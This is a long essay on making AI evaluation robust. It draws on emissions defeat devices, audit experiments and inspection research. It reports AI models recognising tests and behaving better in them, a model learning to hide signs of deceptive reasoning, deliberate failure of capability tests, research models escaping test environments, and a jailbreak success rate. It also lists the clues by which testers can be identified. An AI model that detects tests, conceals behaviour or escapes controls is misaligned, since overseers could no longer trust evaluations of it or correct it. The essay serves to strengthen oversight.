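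Jordan Taylor, a researcher at AISI, holds the personal view that evaluators can currently usually find hidden goals deliberately planted in a model, provided the model is aware of them. Their techniques include white-box methods and writing the beginning of the model's answer for it. Taylor expects oversight to become harder as models grow more capable. A later AISI report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. Planted goals may be easier to find than ones that arise in training, because the researchers who test the method know what they planted.

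A probe can become a target of optimisation like any other measure. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* recounts that when OpenAI penalised its o3 model for deceptive reasoning, the model eventually learned to hide the signs but kept the original behaviour. Training a model until a probe stops detecting test recognition could similarly teach it to recognise tests in a way the probe misses. The evaluator should keep its probes secret from the developer, and the developer should disclose any training that penalised signs of recognition. After such training, a low probe reading or reasoning that shows no sign of recognition is much weaker evidence that the model mistook the test for real use.

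## Testing without notice and after release

An evaluator that tests the product customers are already using doesn't have to imitate ordinary use. Car regulators turned to this approach after Volkswagen spent years selling diesel cars that met emissions limits only in the laboratory.

### How Volkswagen passed the laboratory test

In a laboratory emissions test, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed, published schedule of speeds. The standard US schedule lasts about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues used engine software and technical documents traded by car enthusiasts to work out how Volkswagen's cars recognised the test.

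Whenever the engine started under ordinary conditions, the software began in its clean setting and tracked distance against time. For each of up to seven known test schedules, it stored the least and greatest distance a car following that schedule would have covered at each moment. Once the car was outside all of these ranges, the software switched to its road setting and cut back the emissions controls. Mistaking an ordinary trip for a test did Volkswagen no harm, because the car only ran cleaner than it needed to.

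Cruder clues can also distinguish a test from normal use. In the early 1990s, General Motors' Cadillacs polluted more when the air conditioning was on, and the official test ran with it off. The Fiat 500X cleaned its exhaust catalyst less often after the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, and the European laboratory test lasted about 20 minutes.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit group, funded the study that exposed Volkswagen. It hired a team at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. The award was about $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), and the team rented the cars (CarAdvice, *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*).

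*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and another 5 to 20 times. On rollers in California, the two cars emitted about half and about a third of the limit. Neither showed a fault code. A third car met the limit on most routes and exceeded it, about tenfold, only on hills, so low emissions in ordinary driving were technically possible.

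A gap between laboratory and road emissions does not prove that a car recognises the test, and regulators took another 16 months to formally accuse Volkswagen, in September 2015. The affected cars went back to model year 2009. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already checked a few dozen cars in use each year but had not found the problem. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars in the US were affected, with emissions of up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties and related claims.

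Volkswagen's conduct was extreme, but high emissions on the road were common. The ICCT later reviewed 1,400 tests by government authorities. It judged emissions suspiciously high in 85% of tests on one generation of European diesel cars and 77% of tests on early cars from the next generation.

### What on-road testing changed in Europe

Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a test on real roads as well as one in the laboratory. Regulators initially allowed road emissions to reach 2.1 times the laboratory limit, then reduced this to 1.43 times and, in 2023, to 1.1 times. A 2018 regulation requires national authorities and the European Commission to test cars already in use and check them for defeat devices.

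The reforms seem to have worked well. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) reports road tests of 117 cars by the Commission's scientists. Many of the older diesels far exceeded their limits of 0.18 or 0.08 grams per kilometre, emitting up to several grams. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met the on-road limits.

Roadside measurements provide more independent evidence, because they cover ordinary drivers in their own cars. In *Detected or not?*, Yang, Rushton and Tate analysed 359,502 readings taken in four countries between 2021 and 2023. The newest diesels in good working order emitted so little nitrogen oxide that the instruments could not reliably distinguish it from zero. The European Commission now plans to routinely screen at least 30% of each country's registered cars at the roadside.

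Manufacturers can still design vehicles around the conditions that the on-road test covers. The normal temperature range is 0 to 30°C, with a more lenient standard for slightly colder and hotter days. The rules also restrict speed and climbing. TNO (2019), a Dutch research organisation, warned that some fairly common driving situations fall outside these conditions. *On road vehicle emissions beyond RDE conditions* (2019) therefore covers tests of 21 vehicles outside them. An AI evaluator should likewise reserve some tests for conditions that the published rules don't mention.

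The ICCT (2019) describes a method for finding the clue that a defeat device uses. The tester first confirms that emissions differ between laboratory and road, then changes one test condition at a time. In two cars, small temperature changes sharply increased emissions. Changing the test's length or preparation also affected how the emissions controls worked.

### Predictable and surprise inspections

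Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, measured what happens when people know the inspection schedule. The US government uses local monitors to judge whether counties meet its limits on particle pollution. To save money, many monitors run only every sixth day, and the EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. Zou used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution around these monitors, including on days when they were off.

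Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had been close to the legal limit, and almost vanished when its air had been clean. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, and it disappeared around one that ran every sixth day when that monitor closed. Very little besides the monitoring follows a six-day cycle, so this is strong evidence that people were reacting to the schedule. Cities were 10% more likely to issue public air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the response.

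An average effect of 1.6% is small, but cleaning a city's air for a day takes cooperation from many factories and drivers. An AI company needs only minutes to change how its service handles every request, so announcing a test date could have a much larger effect. A random schedule would remove this opportunity without adding any tests. The cost of testing can also rise more slowly than the number of tests. An air monitor cost about $21,000 a year running every six days and $41,000 running daily.

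Whoever runs a monitor can switch it off at convenient times. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 US pollution monitors for such shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI developer that monitors its own service should have to explain every gap in the records.

Inspecting without notice doesn't always help. Ehlers and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, randomly assigned 23 Danish hospitals to inspections with or without notice. Inspectors checked 113 quality indicators and found no significant difference in compliance. The trial was small enough to miss a modest effect, but much of what hospital inspectors check may also be hard to improve just before a visit. Surprise is most useful when the inspected party can improve quickly and then change back, as the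 developer of an AI service can.

### Testing an AI service as a customer

An evaluator can test a released AI service in six steps:

1. Well before testing, it opens accounts of each kind the developer sells, through people and firms with no visible link to it.
2. It chooses test times at random throughout the year and publishes only how many tests it will run.
3. At those times, it sends fresh questions of the same kinds as in the release test, mixed with ordinary requests.
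4. It sends comparable questions at the same times through an account that the developer knows belongs to the evaluator.
5. After every update, including any that a comparison of outputs reveals, it repeats a short version of the release test.
6. It reads incident reports and a random sample of usage records, and compares the rate of each kind of misconduct with a forecast the developer made before release.

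Testing on random dates makes it hard for a developer to cheat only some of the time. Suppose a developer loosens its safeguards on a quarter of days to save money. Twelve tests on random days would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of those days, but a developer that knew the dates could keep its safeguards in place for all twelve.

Comparing how a service responds to covert accounts and to the evaluator's known account is the closest equivalent to comparing a car on the road with the same car on rollers. If the service refuses 99% of dangerous requests from the known account and 95% from the covert ones, the evaluator needs about 280 requests from the known account and 280 from the covert ones for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The evaluator should assign requests to the two groups at random so that neither group gets harder ones.

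Users report only some faults, and may report more after a news story, so incident reports are better for discovering new kinds of fault than for measuring how common faults are. Usage records are better for measuring rates, but the developer holds them, so the evaluator should choose which records to sample.

The evaluator should decide in advance how far the observed rate may exceed the forecast. If forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.5, as OpenAI's were, a forecast of 10 cases in 100,000 conversations is compatible with a true rate of 15. At that rate, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain 26 or more cases less than 1% of the time, so the evaluator could investigate whenever it finds at least 26.

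### How a developer could recognise the tester

A developer that wants to treat testers better than customers has several clues to work with.

| Clue | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| The name, email address or network location points to the evaluator | Use people and firms with no visible connection to it |
| Several accounts share a payment card or billing address | Give each account its own |
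| A new account immediately sends difficult requests | Open it months earlier and use it normally |
| Requests arrive in batches or at regular intervals | Copy the timing and volume of real customers |
| The questions resemble published tests | Write new ones in the style of ordinary requests |

The accounts need to be independent. If a developer has an 80% chance of recognising each of ten accounts, and the accounts share nothing, it has only an 11% chance of recognising all ten. If they share a payment card, recognising one may expose the rest, and the chance of recognising all ten could stay near 80%.

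The AI model may recognise a tester even if the company doesn't. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) cites an experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel in which models given standard audit questions inferred 94% of the time that they were talking to a researcher. The models' political positions then shifted by 28 to 62 percentage points towards those of the presumed auditor. Using an ordinary account doesn't disguise standard audit questions, so testers also have to word their questions as real customers would.

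Dangerous requests are the hardest to disguise, since developers look for them and may close the accounts that send them. The evaluator should record how many such requests succeed before the developer closes an account, because a real attacker would face the same obstacle. Some developers offer their most capable systems only to approved customers, so an evaluator may need legal authority to apply under an assumed identity.

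### Who may test without the developer's consent

Article 14 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance already allows national authorities to acquire product samples under a cover identity, inspect them and reverse-engineer them. The EU's AI Act extends the regulation to AI systems and lets authorities use these powers remotely, so an official could subscribe to a chatbot under an assumed name.

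The power is useful only where the Act imposes duties. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Liability Handover* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring and education.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and can demand documents from their developers. If the documents are insufficient, or if it is investigating a risk of serious harm on a large scale, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has to provide access through its programming interface or other technical means, which can include source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since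 August 2026.

The developer knows about such an evaluation in advance because it receives a request for access. But when a company builds a product on its own model, the AI Office also has the powers of a market surveillance authority over that product. It could therefore buy the product under a cover identity and test it, then formally request access to the model and compare the results.

AISI and CAISI have no comparable power to demand access, but they can test whatever is already public. CAISI downloaded models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ran them on its own servers, and published its evaluation in September 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting around safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI is part of the US government, so it has an interest in the result,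 but others can repeat the tests because DeepSeek's weights are public.

The evaluation shows that a government can obtain important results without the developer's cooperation, but it came four months after DeepSeek published R1-0528. Even a sound result at release may not last, since AISI found that released models got better at simulated cyberattacks when given larger computing budgets.

### Treating test-dependent behaviour as a defeat device

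Finding that an AI system behaves better in tests does not automatically give a regulator grounds to act. Ferrara proposes applying the idea of a defeat device to AI. Under this definition, an AI system has one if it meets three conditions:

- It responds to some feature that distinguishes a test from ordinary use.
- It changes its behaviour because of that feature, and conceals the change.
- It therefore does better in the test than in use, by the test's own stated criterion.

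The definition covers a model that deliberately fails a test of dangerous abilities, since a low score is the favourable result. It also covers models that learn during training to recognise tests, because it doesn't require anyone to have intended the behaviour. It doesn't cover a filter that openly refuses dangerous requests, because the filter conceals nothing.

To enforce this, Ferrara would borrow four elements from emissions law: required comparison of tests with ordinary use, checks after release, strict liability (which needs no proof of fault) for devices that developers deliberately build, and a right for third parties to bring cases. Ferrara defers to a later paper the question of how the law should treat devices that nobody built.

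The High Court (2026) in London ruled on claims by about 1.6 million people against several carmakers over diesel emissions. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the judge limited the term "defeat device" to devices whose purpose is to make the emissions controls work differently when they sense the test. Leigh Day (2026), the claimants' lawyers, say that only three of the 20 sample vehicles contained one and that British law now differs significantly from the law in much of Europe. If a court applied the same definition to AI, a developer could argue that its model contained no defeat device because it had learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

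The US definition, which Contag and colleagues quote, suits AI better. It covers any device that makes emissions controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use, with exceptions such as preventing damage to the car. Under a similar AI law, a regulator would need to show only that a safeguard works less well in ordinary use than in the test. The developer would then have to show that an exception applied.

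Ferrara's examples apply the concept more broadly than a law should. They include a model that has memorised the answers to a public test, but such a model would give a customer the same answers to the same questions. Its score misleads because the questions no longer measure general ability, and rules on contamination address this problem more directly.

Ferrara proposes a detection method much like the ICCT's, in which the evaluator changes one kind of clue at a time: the wording of the request, technical information such as the account, the apparent identity of the user, the overall mix of questions, or signs of oversight. A large change in behaviour shows which clue matters, although a system could rely on a clue that isn't on the list.

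The published version adds a trial on eight open-weight models. Ferrara reports that all of them could recognise evaluations at rates well above chance, but their behaviour did not always change. They adjusted their opinions to suit the user and changed their tone, but showed no overt demographic discrimination. Evaluators should therefore count recognising a test as a violation only if they also find worse behaviour in ordinary use.

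### Limiting exposure with staged release

Testing after release finds a fault only once people have been exposed to it. This is acceptable when the harm is frequent and reversible, as when a model falsely claims to have searched the web. A developer can usually correct or withdraw an online service within days, whereas regulators did not approve the first repair for Volkswagen's cars until January 2017, 16 months after the formal accusation. Post-release testing is a poor defence against rare but catastrophic failures, such as a model helping someone with a biological weapon, because even one could do unacceptable harm. It is also weak for open-weight models, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

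Staged release limits users' exposure to faults by giving a system to a few users first and to more only if it does well. If n randomly chosen conversations contain no faults, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/n.

| Stage | Conversations | Highest fault rate consistent with a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of users for a week | 7 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
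| 10% of users for a week | 70 million | 1 in 23 million |
| All users for a week | 700 million | 1 in 230 million |

These limits assume that somebody notices every fault. If people notice only a tenth of them, a first week with no noticed faults rules out only fault rates above about 1 in 230,000.

Staged release helps mainly by reducing the harm done while the developer responds. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, users report one case in 50, and the developer investigates after 14 reports and needs three days to fix the problem. About 700 cases will occur before the investigation begins, however many users have the release. If 1% of users have it, another 300 cases occur during the repair, for a total of 1,000. If all users have it, the 14 reports arrive in under two hours, but another 30,000 cases occur during the repair.

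Releasing a system to progressively more users does little to catch very rare faults. A fault that occurs once in a billion conversations has only about a 7% chance of appearing during the first two stages in the table. After full release, it would occur about once every ten days. A system that behaves well until it is widely available would also pass the early stages.

For these dangers, the developer should expand in stages both what the system can do and who can use it. The system could begin without internet access or the ability to run code, and gain each only after separate tests. The developer could offer an open-weight model as an online service first and publish the weights last. OpenAI used a version of this approach in 2019, when it released its GPT-2 language model in four increasingly large sizes over nine months. Before releasing the largest, it said it had seen no strong evidence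 of misuse.

A developer can game a staged release by choosing friendly users or ending a stage as soon as results look good. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance how long each stage will last and what conditions must be met to move on, and should choose users at random from those who will eventually have access. If security requires starting with trusted partners, the first public stage should still be small, because the partners' good record is weak evidence of whether the public will misuse the system.

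## Choosing, paying and equipping evaluators who look for faults

Secret questions and surprise tests achieve little if the evaluator would rather not find faults. An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays is in that position, because it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. The best evidence on how to change this comes from pollution audits in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

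Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably never took all the measurements.

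Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them in a new system with four parts:

- A lottery assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to use.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
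- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

The researchers also rechecked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the researchers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not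 come merely from using better firms.

Factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. A few extreme readings account for much of this fall, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants polluting at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those against plants just above it. More honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

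The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could take a higher fee without improving their work if nobody checked it, and rechecks would be less effective if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. Gujarat made random assignment of auditors a requirement in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

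### What carries over to AI

An AI regulator could directly copy the practice of assigning auditors by lottery and paying them from a central pool. Under the White House accord, each company instead hires its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

Rechecks need more adaptation, because two AI evaluators may get different results if one is better at elicitation, whereas two competent engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings. A regulator could have a second team repeat a sample of the original runs exactly, to check the first team's honesty, and then do its own search for faults, to check the first team's skill. Paying evaluators to agree with each other would be a mistake, because an evaluator that found a fault the others missed would lose money.

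AI evaluators also write far fewer reports than pollution auditors. If a regulator rechecks 20% of reports, an auditor who falsifies five has a 67% chance of having at least one rechecked, but an evaluator who softens a single important report has only a 20% chance. The regulator should therefore recheck perhaps half of all evaluations that decide a release.

### Selecting and rewarding the evaluator

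The regulator should run the lottery separately for each speciality, because a team that can test for help with biological weapons may know little about hacking. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn the client's business, as an AI evaluator would. Brundage and colleagues would add disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for an auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors.

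A levy on developers could fund the pool. If six developers each have four major releases a year and a thorough evaluation costs $2 million, the levy would have to raise $48 million a year. The fee for each evaluation has to cover computing as well as staff, since a small computing budget can make a dangerous model look safe.

A flat fee gives the evaluator little reason to search for longer than it must. A payment for every fault would encourage it to report many trivial ones. The regulator could combine a flat fee with a bonus for serious faults that another team can reproduce, using a severity scale written before the test. But relying on bonuses alone to motivate longer searches is expensive. If another month of searching costs $300,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a serious fault, the bonus has to exceed $3 million for the search to be worthwhile to the evaluator. The regulator would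 spend less by paying for the extra month and checking the records of what the evaluator tried.

### What a clean report is worth

An evaluator that finds nothing should still receive the full flat fee, or it will have a reason to invent faults. But a clean report means little unless readers know how often the evaluator finds faults that exist. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious fault. If the evaluator would find such a fault 80% of the time, a clean report reduces the chance to 8%. If it would find the fault only 20% of the time, the chance is still 26%.

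The regulator can measure an evaluator's detection rate by planting faults. In a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), cited by Duflo and colleagues, an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. An independent laboratory could train hidden faults into copies of a model and mix the copies into the evaluator's ordinary assignments. If the evaluator finds 16 of 20 planted faults, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%. The estimate may be too high for real faults, which can be harder to find than planted ones.

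Two evaluation teams that search separately can also estimate how many faults both have missed. Suppose Team A finds 20 faults, Team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team B found half of Team A's faults, so its 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be 30. The teams have found 25 between them, leaving about five. If only three faults were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, with 68 still to find. This method assumes that the searches are independent and that every fault is equally easy to find. If some faults are obvious to everyone, the lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. A small overlap is therefore a good reason to continue searching, but a large one is weaker evidence that the search is complete.

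An evaluator should lose future assignments if it repeatedly misses planted faults, or if a recheck shows that it didn't run the tests it reported. Missing one difficult fault after a competent search should not be grounds for losing them.

### Who may stop publication

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information, such as trade secrets or instructions for defeating a safeguard, out of a public report. A right to approve the whole report also lets them hide bad results.

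In its 2026 pilot with four companies, METR needed each company's approval to publish that company's non-public material. This protects secrets, but readers cannot tell whether a company withheld evidence because it was confidential or because it was embarrassing. A company that withholds more may also look better than one that is open about its problems. The evaluator should therefore state how many items each company withheld and which conclusions they affected.

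Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is more precise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each removal affects its conclusions. It may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

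*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants developers to have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but the developer could sell the faulty model in the meantime. A regulator could let the developer postpone publication only for as long as it also postpones releasing the model. If the model is already on sale, the regulator could set a fixed deadline for publication.

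Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. A gate should always require that the regulator receive the full report, since the regulator cannot make a sound decision from a version the developer has edited.

### Hired auditors, governments, bounties, rivals and researchers

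No single kind of evaluator has the right incentives, skills and access for every test.

| Evaluator | Reason to look hard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | Wants a good reputation with outsiders | Also wants the next contract |
| Auditor assigned by a regulator | Loses assignments for careless work | Too few qualified teams |
| Government testers | Have a duty to the public | Political pressure and limited budgets |
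| Open bounty hunters | Earn money only by finding faults | An unclaimed prize proves little |
| Rival developers | Gain customers if a competitor looks bad | May exaggerate faults or learn secrets |
| Independent researchers | Want to publish discoveries | Poor access and legal risk |

Government testers are most valuable where the danger involves classified knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessment may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers may lack data or expertise.

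A bounty is a prize for anyone who finds a specified fault. It attracts people no auditor would have thought to hire, and the sponsor pays only for success. But the prize has to be large when success is unlikely. If a skilled person values their time at $100 an hour and has a 5% chance of succeeding after 200 hours, the prize has to be at least $400,000. An unclaimed prize is evidence of safety only if able people tried to win it, so the organiser should record who took part and for how long. The regulator should run the bounty, because a developer could require winners to keep their discoveries secret.

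Rival developers have the expertise and computing power to find faults that smaller evaluators would miss. Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models in 2025, and researchers at Cohere helped expose the private testing on Chatbot Arena. A regulator could accept evidence from rivals but act on it only after a neutral team has reproduced it. Rivals should test only the public product, since deeper access would reveal trade secrets.

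Independent researchers can also test public products, but companies can close their accounts or threaten them with legal action. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US government's NTIA, lists claims of copyright infringement, breach of contract and evasion of technical controls among the risks. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* describes a review of seven major companies' policies and notes that many companies block requests and limit their models in ways that keep researchers from finding safety problems.

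*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who work in good faith and follow rules for disclosing faults, and that they also protect those researchers from losing their accounts. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop supported such protections, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Criminals could pose as researchers, so Brundage and colleagues would protect only people who follow established good practice. A regulator could let an independent body decide who qualifies, since a company that makes the decision could exclude its critics.

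### How much access evaluators need

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and combines access and information into three levels.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send requests and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
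| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internals, such as log probabilities | Substantial | Large improvements in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Also examine the full internal activity and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or results that decide a release |

By these criteria, an evaluation that acts as a gate may call for the highest level of access. White-box access lets the evaluator retrain the model to remove refusals and check whether it recognises tests. Charnock and colleagues believe the three levels match the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which does not define those standards concretely.

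Time can be as important as access. Evaluators may get from less than a week to more than 20 working days with a model before release. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's time horizon evaluation needs longer than that, so a developer that allows only a few days rules it out without refusing it.

These access levels describe what an evaluator receives, whereas the four assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence its conclusion deserves. An evaluator with access to a model's weights can still reach a weak conclusion if it relies on the developer's account of how the company uses the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The second level requires more non-public information, less reliance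 on the company's statements and an assessment of the whole organisation, including its security and internal use of AI.

Developers object that more access creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues agree that evaluators could leak ways around safeguards, work out a model's size and design from its log probabilities, or carry one company's methods to another. A version of the model without refusals could also help a malicious evaluator launch a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of every action, and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not remove them. Developers can also let evaluators analyse a model's internal activity through a restricted interface, without handing over its weights.

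Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that the evaluator, like the developer, has secrets to protect. The evaluator could examine records and internal activity on the developer's premises, and run its final test questions only on secure hardware.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some dangers arise before there is a finished model to test. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* describes recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified these events.

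Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It favours placing evaluators inside companies because a model can do serious damage while the company is using it internally, the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Apollo provides such evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

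In the same month, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that developers begin such assessments immediately. It said the assessments should cover at least the monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, the agents' security controls and permissions, and the alignment of models. It called for continuous work, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. It also recommended giving evaluators the same access as staff who do similar work.

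OpenAI's first agreements are narrower. METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. He welcomes the programme but argues it does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

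Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes an important objection in its title. An evaluator that reads 3,000 randomly chosen records of a company's internal AI use and finds no misconduct can be 95% confident that the rate of misconduct is below about 1 in 1,000, provided it would have recognised any misconduct in them. If the company chose the 3,000 records, the evaluator has the same access but cannot conclude anything about the rest. The evaluator should therefore draw its own samples and state in advance what result would count against the company.

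Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising embedded evaluations around specific safety claims that evaluators try to confirm or refute. It warns that these evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. A regulator could address the last problem by requiring the company to answer each serious finding in writing before continuing the activity in question.

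Evaluators inside a company may also become dependent on it. They need its permission to do their work, and a comment on the essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* mentions evaluation staff who worry about losing access to models if they speak out. Friendships formed over several months can have a similar effect. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms became more honest under better incentives. However, those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant.

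The access agreement should run for a fixed term, and the developer should need an outside arbitrator's consent to end it early. Evaluators should rotate between companies, and neither they nor their employer should accept a job, investment or takeover offer from a company they have recently assessed.

### When employees talk to evaluators

Employees often know where to look for faults, but they may risk their jobs by telling an evaluator. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety.

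Korbak says that OpenAI's stated objection was to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals might have discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The public evidence does not show who is right. A company needs to protect confidential information, and an employee could disclose too much while doing legitimate safety work.

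But the dispute shows how risky contact with evaluators can be when the two sides disagree about the rules. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may say less to evaluators as a result. The evaluator and the company should agree in writing on which subjects employees may discuss, who may approve exceptions, and how to handle secrets. The company should not be able to dismiss an employee for a conversation that follows those rules, and an independent person should decide disputed cases. Employees also need a private channel to the regulator, because a company that attends every interview can discourage honest answers without forbidding them.

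Apollo must get OpenAI to confirm employees' statements before publishing them. This prevents Apollo from publishing mistaken claims, but it has a similar weakness, because asking for confirmation may reveal who made the statement. Apollo can avoid this by using the conversation only as a lead and finding the evidence in the company's records.

### Whether evaluators can keep up

Developers are using AI to speed up their own research. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that Claude made the training code for a small model 3 times faster in a May 2025 test and 52 times faster in April 2026. Claude also led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Evaluators can also use AI to write tests, try attacks and read records, but people still have to decide which findings are real and serious.

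Suppose an evaluation takes a team 20 working days, of which 10 require human judgment. If AI makes the rest ten times faster, the evaluation still takes 11 days. Without AI, the team could cover three developers if each released a model every 12 weeks, but only one if releases came every four weeks. With AI, it could cover slightly fewer than two on the four-week schedule.

AI-assisted testing also helps developers, who can run the same tools before the evaluation and fix the faults they find. This makes products safer, but the remaining faults are the ones those tools miss. Evaluators therefore need some methods that developers have not seen. They also should not rely solely on a developer's model to judge that model or closely related ones.

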